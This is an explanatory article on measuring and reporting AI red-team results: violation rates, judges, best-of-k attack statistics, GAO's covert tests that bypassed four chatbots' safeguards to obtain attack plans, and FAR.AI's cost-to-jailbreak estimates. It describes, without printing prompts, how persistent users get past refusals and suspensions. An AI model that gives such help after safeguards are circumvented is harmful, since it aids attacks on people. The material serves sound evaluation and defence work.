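# Quantitative reporting of AI red-team and safety evaluation results

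## What a safety test of an AI system produces

Quantitative reporting of AI safety tests means stating in numbers how often an AI system breaks the rules that apply to it, and on what kinds of request. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what a user types. Before release, developers send the system many requests, including many it should decline, and examine the replies. They publish some of the results with the product. Researchers use similar results to compare models and defences, and auditors and regulators look to them for evidence that a system is fit for use.

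A published result is often a percentage with a margin of error. In its *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025), Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of requests that violated company policy, compared with 97.27% for the previous model. About 1.2% of the newer model's replies were therefore harmful, and about 2.7% of the older model's. These percentages mean little to a reader who does not know what counted as harmful, which requests the company sent, and who or what marked the replies.

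### The parts of a test

Consider an invented bank that plans to put an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions, and wants to test it first.

The invented bank needs a written policy on what its assistant may produce or do. The policy prohibits investment advice that the bank has no licence to give, help with fraud, discriminatory statements about who deserves credit, and disclosure of another customer's data. A policy violation is any output that breaks one of these rules. If the system is an AI agent that can operate other software, for example to move money, any action that breaks a rule is also a violation.

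Testers often work without a written policy. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, reviewed 76 research papers on attacks meant to elicit harmful output from language models. They found that 23 of the papers gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. A public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 did use a written policy. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A flaw meant a departure from the model card, the document that sets out what a model is for and how it should behave. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The card's broad wording could be read as endorsing that use, so the organisers amended the card to exclude it and left the model unchanged.

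The test set comes next. It is the collection of inputs, called prompts, that the testers send to the system. The invented bank writes 400 prompts, 100 for each prohibition.

The prompts go to a system, which usually consists of a model along with the operator's standing instructions, which are placed before every conversation, any filters on inputs and outputs, and various settings. At DEF CON, the organisers paired OLMo with a filter, WildGuard. While processing reports, they discovered that they had connected the two more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the software asked OLMo to refuse but did not guarantee a refusal. Many of the participants' reports were therefore partly about that connection.

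The system may also answer the same prompt differently each time. A language model chooses each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how often it chooses something other than the most likely piece. To measure how this affects refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four openly available models, 20 times each (five random starting points at each of four temperatures). Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. Even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most likely piece and should give the same reply every time, the label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware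 and to inconsistent labelling.

These were small models, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to the largest commercial systems. But those systems also sample their replies randomly, so a single reply is weak evidence of how a system responds to a prompt. For one of Larsen's models, a single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time. The hypothetical bank therefore sends each prompt five times and collects 2,000 outputs.

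A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides which of the 2,000 replies are violations. The crudest judge is a program that searches for refusal phrases ("I can't help with that") and counts every reply without one as a violation. Other judges are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, and general language models that follow written marking instructions. Wan and colleagues illustrate how much judges can disagree with the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an absurd headline about a pizza-powered car, noting that it is false. The phrase-matching program counts this as a successful attack because the reply contains no refusal phrase, but a human reader may well see a harmless joke.

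*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the judge from the criteria that the judge is supposed to apply. For a company policy, the criteria would be an expert's considered ruling on whether a reply breaks it. Testers want to know how the criteria apply to an output, but they nearly always have only the judge's verdict, a yes or no on that output. The reported number of violations is a count of these verdicts, so it includes any mistakes the judge made.

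Testers also have to define a trial, which may be one output, one prompt, one run of an agent through a task, or an entire testing campaign. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the number of trials. When the inputs are deliberate attempts to cause violations, researchers usually call this the attack success rate.

### Red teaming, benchmarking and penetration testing

Three kinds of test go by names that people often swap.

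The *International AI Safety Report* glossary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams look for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, this often means looking for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour, which programs can also do. Red teamers drop approaches that fail and pursue those that work, so their search produces a set of failures and the inputs that caused them.

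Benchmarking runs every system on the same fixed test set and computes a score. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on experience from Microsoft's AI red team, clearly distinguishes benchmarking from red teaming. A benchmark makes it easy to compare many models on common data, but it can only measure kinds of harm that its creators had already thought of. Red teaming takes far more human effort and can find new kinds of harm, which may then be used to build a new benchmark.

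Penetration testing is older than either and comes from computer security. Authorised testers attack a system, network or application to find its weaknesses before a real intruder does. One definition in the *penetration testing* glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that testers often use real attackers' tools on real systems and data, and that most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one alone. The result is typically a binary finding of whether the testers got in, with the route they used if they did.

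A binary finding is very informative for an ordinary software flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that traditional security vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. But when a prompt has drawn a harmful reply from a language model once, the tester may not know how likely it is to work again, has little insight into why it worked, and may face disagreement over whether the reply was harmful at all. A success rate can address only the first of these problems, and measuring it requires sending the prompt again.

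In practice these kinds of test overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) had the impression at DEF CON that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing with hostile prompts, while most attendees from the security world still associated the term with breaking into networks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of the practice. Red teaming can also produce counts. In one Microsoft operation, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand to see how the generator depicted people whose gender the prompt had left open. Much of the research described as red teaming consists of running a standard list of hostile prompts through a model and scoring the replies automatically, which is closer to a benchmark. The invented bank's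 test is also mixed, because its 400 prompts are fixed and many of them are attempts to make the assistant misbehave.

### From examples to rates

Much of the early work on red teaming language models aimed to collect examples. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to make Anthropic's models behave badly in conversation, and released a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people. The researchers chose to let the workers decide what counted as "harmful" and had them rate their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. The researchers compared average ratings across models of different sizes and training, but these averages cannot show how often a model broke a rule, because the researchers had not set one.

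*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had reported a frequency a few months earlier, using an automated test. One language model generated questions, the chatbot under test replied, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 of the replies to half a million questions, or 3.7%. When programs ask the questions and mark the replies, calculating the rate requires no extra data collection because the log already contains both counts.

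Such a rate depends on the test questions as well as the chatbot. In the same experiment, Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and its questions raised the same chatbot's rate from 3.7% to over 40%. The new test set was narrower as well as harder, with 78% of its questions containing the same word. A reader who saw only the two rates would reasonably conclude that they belonged to different chatbots.

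Rates have since become the usual way to report results. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a shift from qualitative information about weaknesses to quantitative information, often attack success rates, which people use to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. They think many of those claims lack support. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate.

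At DEF CON in 2024, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to draw a bad reply. The previous year, CSET recalls, they had looked for one-off prompts that did so. Many still submitted single prompts in 2024, and McGregor and colleagues sent most of these back because one failure might point to a systematic problem or might be an accident of sampling. Partway through the event, they introduced bounties of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. They received many $50 submissions, and by the end of the first day they had stopped paying the small bounty for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a system's safeguards. One security engineer was frustrated when they refused his single prompts and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks, but he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left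 with $2,350.

A system that declined every request would never violate a policy on harmful content, but it would be useless. Developers therefore now tend to report how often a system declines requests that the policy allows, known as over-refusal, alongside how often its responses are harmless. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026), for example, reports both rates.

### One run, three reports

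In the invented bank's results, the judge marked 60 of the 2,000 outputs as violations, and these came from 24 of the 400 prompts.

| Policy area (invented bank) | Prompts | Outputs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed investment advice | 100 | 500 | 30 |
| Help with fraud | 100 | 500 | 18 |
| Discriminatory statements on credit | 100 | 500 | 10 |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 100 | 500 | 2 |
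| All areas | 400 | 2,000 | 60 |

The assistant broke the policy in half of the 120 outputs it produced for the 24 troublesome prompts. The judge found no violations in its outputs for the other 376 prompts.

The bank's testers can accurately report this run in at least three ways. They can write "violations found" and attach the worst exchange, as a penetration tester would, though the wording would be the same for one violation as for sixty. They can write that 3.0% of outputs (60 of 2,000) violated the policy, or that 6.0% of prompts (24 of 400) led to a violation. The second percentage is double the first because it counts prompts rather than outputs, not because the assistant behaved differently. In all three reports, a leaked account balance counts as much as an unlicensed share tip, because the testers assigned no severity scores. None of the reports shows whether the model, a filter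 or some other component let the violations through.

Several people will want to read the bank's report, and which of the three reports each one needs depends on their task. An engineer has to stop the violations, a manager has to decide whether the assistant goes live, an auditor has to check the testers' claim without having seen the tests, and a regulator may want to compare this bank with another.

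## What a single proven failure shows

A report that gives only "violations found" and the worst exchange works well for ordinary software, but the reasons it works there only partly apply to a language model.

### How a penetration tester reports a flaw

Suppose the invented bank also hires penetration testers to examine its ordinary online banking site, which contains no AI. One of them logs in as a customer, requests a statement from someone else's account, and receives it. She begins her written finding with the weakness: the server checks whether a user has logged in but not whose account the statement comes from. She includes the exact request and the server's reply so that the bank's engineers can repeat the demonstration. She also adds a severity score to help them decide what to repair first, and recommends that the server check account ownership on every request. Once the engineers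 have added the check, she sends the same request again to confirm that the server refuses it.

The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of computer security teams, maintains. To use the version that FIRST set out in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1* (2019), a tester answers eight questions about the flaw. Four are about how easy it is to exploit: from where an attacker can reach it, whether special conditions must hold, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. Three are about the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or services. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. Each answer has a fixed number, and if the damage stays within one component, the tester calculates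 the score like this:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Base score = exploitability + impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

An attacker can reach the invented bank's flaw over the internet (0.85), under no special conditions (0.77), with an ordinary customer's login (0.62) and no help from the victim (0.85). These values give an exploitability score of about 2.84. The flaw seriously compromises confidentiality (0.56) but doesn't let anyone alter or block anything, so the impact score is about 3.60. The sum of the two scores rounds up to 6.5, which FIRST labels medium (4.0 to 6.9).

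The calculation has no term for how often the attack works. The closest is attack complexity, which has only two values. "Low" means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. If the tester had chosen "high", the 0.77 would have become 0.44 and the score would have dropped to 5.3. In version 4.0 (2023), FIRST replaced the formula with a lookup based on experts' rankings and added a separate metric for conditions outside the attacker's control, including whether the attack may need several launches before it succeeds. That metric also has only two values, so an attack that works half the time gets the same value as one that works once in ten thousand attempts.

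CVSS is also hard to apply to some AI failures. It fits a leaked account balance well, because that is a loss of confidentiality. But unlicensed investment advice and discriminatory statements about credit do not damage data or interrupt service, so CVSS is of little use to the bank in scoring them.

### Why a yes or no is usually enough

Penetration testers seldom mind the lack of a frequency, because most programs do the same thing every time they receive the same input. A server without an ownership check will send the statement to anyone who requests it in the right way, and a tester who succeeded 500 times in a row would have learned nothing after the first. The retest relies on the same consistency, so one refusal shows that the check is in place. The check will normally stay there until someone changes the code.

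Some flaws are exceptions because an attack on them works only if two operations inside the computer happen to overlap. In 2024 the security company Qualys described one such flaw, which it named regreSSHion, in OpenSSH, the software that administrators use to log in to remote servers. Its researchers needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit the right moment, which took three to four hours. The flaw's CVSS score of 8.1 accounts for the special conditions but would have been the same if ten attempts had been enough, a difference that would matter to an administrator deciding how urgently to act.

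The same flaw shows that repairs do not always last. The developers of OpenSSH fixed it in 2006, but a code change in 2020 accidentally brought it back, and it remained in released versions for more than three years. Penetration testers must have examined a great many servers running those versions during that time without reporting it. When testers find nothing, it means they did not get in with the methods and time they had, and someone else still might.

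### The case for binary findings about AI

A single demonstration is less informative for a language model than for a system that responds the same way every time. Larsen's repeated sampling showed that a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Many AI red teamers still report what they found without reporting how often it happens, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so.

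If a bank claims that its assistant never discloses another customer's data, one confirmed disclosure proves the claim false. The tester doesn't need a representative test set or statistics to show this. She does need to confirm that the data were real, since a language model can make up an account balance, and it helps if she can reproduce the disclosure.

The next premise is that for some harms, knowing that a failure is possible settles the decision. The invented bank's manager may want to know how often the assistant gives unlicensed investment advice, because the bank might be able to correct an occasional lapse with a disclaimer and a follow-up message. But she would probably stop the launch over either of the two disclosures of customer data in the test. For help with a weapon that could kill many people, the tolerable number of failures is lower still. A determined attacker can also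 keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The last premise is that red teamers search for failures nobody has described yet, and a search is a poor basis for a rate. Suppose a tester at the invented bank tries 30 approaches that fail, learns something from each, and succeeds with the 31st. Dividing one by 31 gives about 3%, but that mostly reflects how quickly she learned. A more experienced colleague might succeed on the fourth attempt and report 25% for the same assistant.

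Microsoft's AI red team takes this view, and one of the eight lessons from Bullwinkel and colleagues is headed "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". In one operation, the team asked whether scammers could use a language model to talk people out of their money, and built a working prototype from a model and speech software. That answered the question, whereas measuring a success rate would have required someone to define what to count first.

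### Frequency, effort and comparison

A single proven failure shows that a system can fail, but this is a weaker statement about a language model than about a web server. A model assigns some probability to every possible next piece of text, so unless its settings cut off the unlikely ones, it can produce almost any text, harmful or not. The finding only becomes informative when the tester also reports how likely the output is or how much work it takes to get it.

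Leaving out the frequency also undermines the retest. In the invented bank's run, the 24 troublesome prompts produced violations in half of their outputs. If the engineers claimed to have repaired the assistant but its behavior had not changed, a tester who sent one of these prompts again would still have an even chance of getting an acceptable reply. The chance of getting five acceptable replies in a row would be only about 3%, so she would need several replies to check the repair, whereas the penetration tester needed only one refusal.

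The point about determined attackers also has limits, because it assumes that one bad reply is enough to cause the harm, that the attacker can recognise it among hundreds of others, and that the operator won't notice 300 suspicious requests and close the account. If any of these assumptions is false, an attack that works 1% of the time is much less dangerous than one that works every time. A manager who reads only "violations found" can't tell which kind of attack was found.

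Yes-or-no findings do little to help compare systems, because skilled testers with enough time tend to find a failure in every one. If the bank were choosing between four assistants and had one proven failure for each, those failures would give it no reason to prefer any of them. If an assistant was easy to break last year and takes a hundred times as much work to break now, its developer would receive the same finding both times.

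### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing office of Congress, produced an unusually prominent binary finding after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, describes tests investigators ran in the spring, without the companies' knowledge, on the four most used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the investigators tested the consumer versions of the time, which were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

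GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill or injure many people, and an attack on the power grid that would damage the economy. The investigators randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to each scenario, so each chatbot faced only one. GAO calls the chatbots Platforms A to D in the published results and does not disclose which is which.

The safeguards on all four platforms responded to the investigators by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed them each time and obtained attack information in less than 12 hours per platform. The suggested attacks were a vehicle bomb (Platforms A and B), a drone attack on substations (Platform C) and a firearms attack on substations (Platform D). GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and concluded that it was enough to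 plan and carry out an attack.

This refutes any claim that these products' safeguards, as they stood that spring, reliably kept such information from a persistent user. That may be enough for a legislator who wants to know whether the problem exists. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who explained the work, said much the same in an agency video, where he noted that Congress had asked GAO to look at an issue and that it is an issue, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

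But the published report lacks much of what a penetration tester's finding would include. It contains a demonstration, but GAO understandably withheld the prompts and methods because others might use them. It has no severity score or recommended fix, since GAO normally addresses its recommendations to government agencies and these are private products. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked GAO in October for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Outside researchers have the reverse problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a way around their safeguards once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to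 tell them.

What each chatbot contributed is also not entirely clear. The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that GAO did not consistently separate these sources. GAO referred OpenAI to the report's methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately supplied information that could be used in an attack. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports errors in the plans, including inaccurate maps, physical barriers that the chatbots overlooked, and a proposed date on which the expected event was not taking place. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not test every instruction. The proven failure is therefore that all four chatbots gave substantial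 help with planning an attack. The tests were not designed to determine whether any of them could have supplied a working plan to a person who brought no knowledge of their own.

Anthropic raised the statistical objections most directly, and GAO accepted several of them. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed that its results described the chatbots only at the time of testing, that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance, and that the results could not show which platform was safer. If each testing campaign counts as one trial, GAO ran one trial per platform, and one success in one trial is compatible with almost any underlying rate. GAO also tested the platforms on different scenarios. If breaking Platform A had taken eleven hours and breaking Platform C had taken two, the difference might have come from better safeguards on A, from chatbots being stricter about bombs than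 about substations, or from one investigator doing better that day.

Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had no baseline. To measure uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what people can do without it, GAO would have needed a group working on the same scenarios with an ordinary search engine. According to IBTimes UK, GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO describes such an advantage in the summary on its website, where it acknowledges that the information was not new but adds that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The hours come from the tests, but GAO did not measure the weeks or months in this study, although they may well be a fair estimate by people who know the subject.

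### The same conversations as a rate

GAO could have reported its test logs in other ways. Walsh recalled discussing more than 300 of the prompts with one of the companies, which he did not name. Its representatives said that a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. According to FedScoop, he replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", and that GAO had still obtained the information it was after.

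The company's three thirds add up to the whole, which leaves almost no room for violations, though rounding may have hidden some bad replies. Someone could also assemble a harmful plan from answers that look benign one at a time. By the company's account, the violation rate was close to zero if each reply counts as a trial, but one out of one if the whole campaign counts as a single trial. Counting replies is useful to a company that wants to know how its chatbot treats individual requests. GAO wanted to know whether a persistent person could get what they came for, so the number of refusals along the way matters only as a sign of how much persistence it took.

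The companies' other replies mostly concerned the system that GAO had tested. Google, which makes Gemini, noted that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it had since improved its safeguards and that it moderates accounts differently by type, because it regards paid accounts in the United States, which GAO had used, as lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, GAO's result for Grok holds for paid US accounts, and an investigator with a free account might have found the safeguards harder to get past.

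Anthropic said it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. This is a reasonable design, but it makes a binary finding harder to interpret, because some layers act after a harmful reply has gone out. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat history, though GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. GAO counted all of these as reactions by the safeguards but still recorded that the investigators had got past them. A real attacker would also have had the information by then. But a company that has noticed an attacker can report the case to the police, and a yes-or-no result about the output doesn't reflect that.

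Unlike the other companies, OpenAI reran the prompts behind 325 responses it had reviewed, using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that Astra generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI also judged that three responses from the original tests fell short of its policies, and said that Astra refused the prompts that had led to them. GAO did not independently verify any of these claims.

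The replay resembles a penetration tester's retest, which would be good evidence of a repair if the program were deterministic. It is weaker evidence here, partly because the company graded the results itself, but also because GAO's investigators chose each message based on the older model's last reply. Astra would have replied differently, and they would have tried something else. The replay turned their search into a fixed test set, which the newer model handled better. This is evidence that the old route has become less likely to work, but only a fresh attempt by the same investigators would show how long they would now take to succeed.

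### The cost of finding a failure

GAO's "less than 12 hours" is the most useful number in its results, because it is a rough measure of effort. Effort suits red teaming better than a violation rate does, because it can account for testers learning as they search. Measuring effort also fits what defenders can realistically hope for. Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt that anyone can make an AI system impossible to break, and suggest that developers aim to make attacks take more effort, as in the rest of computer security.

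The invented bank could easily record how much effort each failure took. Its testers might report that a customer with no technical knowledge needed two hours to obtain someone else's account balance. If the same kind of customer needed three days after the next round of changes, the bank would have reason to think the changes had helped, even though both reports would contain a proven failure.

FAR.AI, a research organisation that Gleave heads, has compared commercial models by the effort needed to break their safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They found no reusable method below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both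 failed at far lower cost. The four estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred, which implies that the cheaper of these two took less than about $140.

GAO's finding would have been the same for all four of these models, since each either failed or might have failed against an attacker with a larger budget. The dollar estimates show how the models differ, and because FAR.AI tested them under the same conditions, the differences are more likely to come from the safeguards. The two sets of results are consistent, even though GAO got past the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT within hours. GAO mostly tested other versions, and its investigators needed to succeed only once, with one plan, while FAR.AI was looking for a method that an attacker could use repeatedly.

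FAR.AI counts a method only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. The researchers measure a success rate and compare it with this threshold, but they use only the yes-or-no result in the cost estimate. As a result, a single lucky reply can't ruin a model's ranking, and the estimate gives the cost of something an attacker would find worth paying for.

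The threshold also discards information. It excludes a method that works on 74% of requests just as it excludes one that works on 5%, although the first would be nearly as useful to an attacker as a method that passes. Someone who needs an answer to a single question may be content with a much lower success rate than either. Lowering the threshold to half of the requests would reduce the costs or leave them the same, and it might change the order of the models. Three quarters is a defensible choice, but a reader who sees only the dollar figures could easily mistake them for the cost of obtaining any harmful answer at all.

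The $14,000 figure also depends on a search that found no cheaper method. As with a penetration test that finds no vulnerabilities, the search may have missed something, and other attackers may know cheaper methods. The estimate applies only to the person who has to discover the method. Because the method is reusable by definition, anyone who obtains a copy can try it for little more than the price of the requests until the developer learns of it and blocks it.

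## How often the system fails, and out of what

When FAR.AI requires a method to work on more than three quarters of harmful requests, "work" might mean that the first attempt succeeded, or that one attempt in fifty did. A method that needs many attempts could meet the threshold if the testers allow fifty per request but miss it if they allow only one. Every violation rate is ambiguous in this way until the testers state the denominator.

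### Violations divided by trials

The hard part of calculating a violation rate is deciding what counts as one trial. Each trial needs a yes-or-no outcome, so testers who count anything larger than a single output also need a rule for combining outputs. The invented bank reported that 6.0% of its prompts led to a violation, counting a prompt if at least one of its five outputs was a violation. If it had required at least three, the rate could not have exceeded 5.0%, because with 60 violations in total, at most 20 of the 400 prompts could have had three each.

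The bank's other figure, 3.0% of outputs, is also its one-shot rate, which is the chance that a single output is a violation, averaged over prompts. The two figures match only because the bank sent every prompt the same number of times. If a tester sends one of the prompts that had produced violations another 500 times and gets 250 more violations, the log will contain 310 violations in 2,500 outputs, or 12.4%, even though the assistant hasn't changed and the average over prompts is still about 3%.

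### Repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one output to a particular prompt is a violation. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k outputs are acceptable is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one violation in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a prompt with a 2% chance of a violation, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

That formula applies to one prompt. The best-of-k rate for a whole test set is the share of prompts for which at least one of k attempts gives a violation. To calculate it, testers have to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results. Putting the average rate into the formula instead assumes that every prompt is equally likely to give a violation. For the invented bank, an average of 3.0% and five attempts would give 14.1%, or about 56 of the 400 prompts. The bank found only 24, because its violations all came from a few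 prompts.

This matters a great deal when there are many attempts. Suppose the invented bank is also considering two assistants from outside suppliers, both with a one-shot rate of 2%. With the "even" assistant, every prompt draws a violation 2% of the time. With the "patchy" assistant, 2 prompts in 100 draw a violation every time and the other 98 never do. The table adds a "mixed" assistant, with which 10 prompts in 100 draw a violation 20% of the time and the rest never do.

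| Invented assistant | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| Mixed | 2% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Patchy | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The even and patchy assistants are the two extremes. Extra attempts raise the chance of a failure by a smaller factor on prompts that already fail often, so for a given average, the best-of-k rate is highest when all prompts have the same chance of failing. It is lowest when every prompt either always fails or never does, in which case it equals the one-shot rate. If a report gives only "2% of outputs", the best-of-50 rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 64%.

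The bank would probably prefer the patchy assistant. Someone running a script for an afternoon could get a violation from the even assistant on most of the prompts, while the patchy assistant has faults on only two prompts, which its engineers can find in a single pass. The preference could reverse if those two prompts were questions that customers ask every day. The bank can't choose from the mean alone, so testers need to report the spread over prompts as well.

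A chart of how many prompts failed 0%, 20%, 40% of the time, and so on, would do this well. Best-of-k rates at a few values of k would also work, and the bank can calculate some of them without sending anything more. If a prompt drew two violations in five outputs, seven of the ten possible pairs of outputs contain at least one violation, so the estimate for two attempts is 70%. Averaging these estimates over all 400 prompts gives the best-of-2 rate. The bank could also count a prompt only if all k attempts succeed, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. At 50 attempts, this gives practically zero for the even assistant and 2% for the patchy one.

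Testers can also distort a rate by stopping early. If they allow up to 50 attempts per prompt but move on after the first violation, they will make one attempt on each of the patchy assistant's two bad prompts and 50 on each of the other 98. That gives two violations in 4,902 attempts, or 0.04%, for an assistant whose one-shot rate is 2%. The even assistant would still come out at about 2%. Stopping early is a sensible way to save money if the testers want a best-of-50 rate, but they can't report violations divided by attempts as a one-shot rate.

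### Predicting the result of a thousand attempts

The invented bank's five outputs per prompt are too few to estimate a best-of-1,000 rate. A prompt that gave five acceptable replies may have no chance of producing a violation or a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a thousand attempts could reveal the difference. Making 1,000 attempts at every prompt would take 400,000 outputs.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try to predict such rates from smaller tests. They assume that the chances of the individual prompts follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape, and its average is α / (α + β). A small α means that many prompts have a chance close to zero. For large k they derive:

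- Best-of-k rate ≈ 1 − C × k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of prompts for which no attempt has succeeded shrinks as a power of k, at a rate set by α. In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the one-shot rate 9%. Under their model, the best-of-k rate is then about 41% at 10 attempts, 74% at 100 and 89% at 1,000. If every prompt had the same 9% chance, the rate would be 61% at 10 attempts and practically 100% at 100. Prompts that rarely succeed lower the best-of-k rate, but they also keep it rising long after it would have levelled off if all prompts had the same chance.

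Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They caution that a fitted α applies only to the combination of prompts, attack, model and judge it was fitted on.

They also found that the better of two attack methods can depend on k, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, one method had a lower success rate than the other on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A researcher who reported only first attempts would have recommended the less effective method for an attacker willing to make fifteen.

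*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a similar pattern in models that attempt mathematics problems repeatedly. On any single problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems falls much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems have tiny chances of success. One version of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, lacked enough of these very small chances when attacked repeatedly, and the attacks' success rate didn't follow the power law. Testers should therefore check how success chances are distributed in their own data before they extrapolate from it.

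A system that will receive a million queries has to handle the one-in-a-million query, which a modest test set probably doesn't contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore extrapolates from the ten test prompts most likely to cause a failure and doesn't use the average.

All of these calculations depend on an assumption about how attempts relate to each other. Independence is a reasonable assumption when a program resends the same prompt in a new conversation, but a poor one when a person adapts to each reply or an operator suspends the account after the tenth attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that near-identical repeats, randomly varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves. It recommends that testers report both per-attempt and cumulative results, along with how varied the attempts were and what happened after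 an early success. It treats requests spread over several turns of a conversation as a separate measurement, which the formula can't produce from single-turn results.

### When two rates can be compared

An attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if their estimands are comparable. Their analogy is a medical trial. If 70% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 60% of patients on the old drug were alive after three, those figures would not show that the new drug was better, however many patients had taken part, because they measure survival over different periods.

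To fix the estimand, they ask testers to write down a threat model with three parts. The invented bank's threat model for fraud might look like this:

- **Criterion:** what counts as success. Here it is the bank's rule against helping with fraud, as an expert would apply it (the judge only approximates this).
- **Distribution of goals:** what attackers want, and how often they want each thing. The bank's 100 fraud prompts are supposed to be a sample from this distribution.
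- **Conditions:** what the attackers know, what access and resources they have, and what settings the assistant runs under.

Testers also have to say how they combine individual attempts into a single result for each goal, because one-shot and best-of-k rates differ even when everything else is the same.

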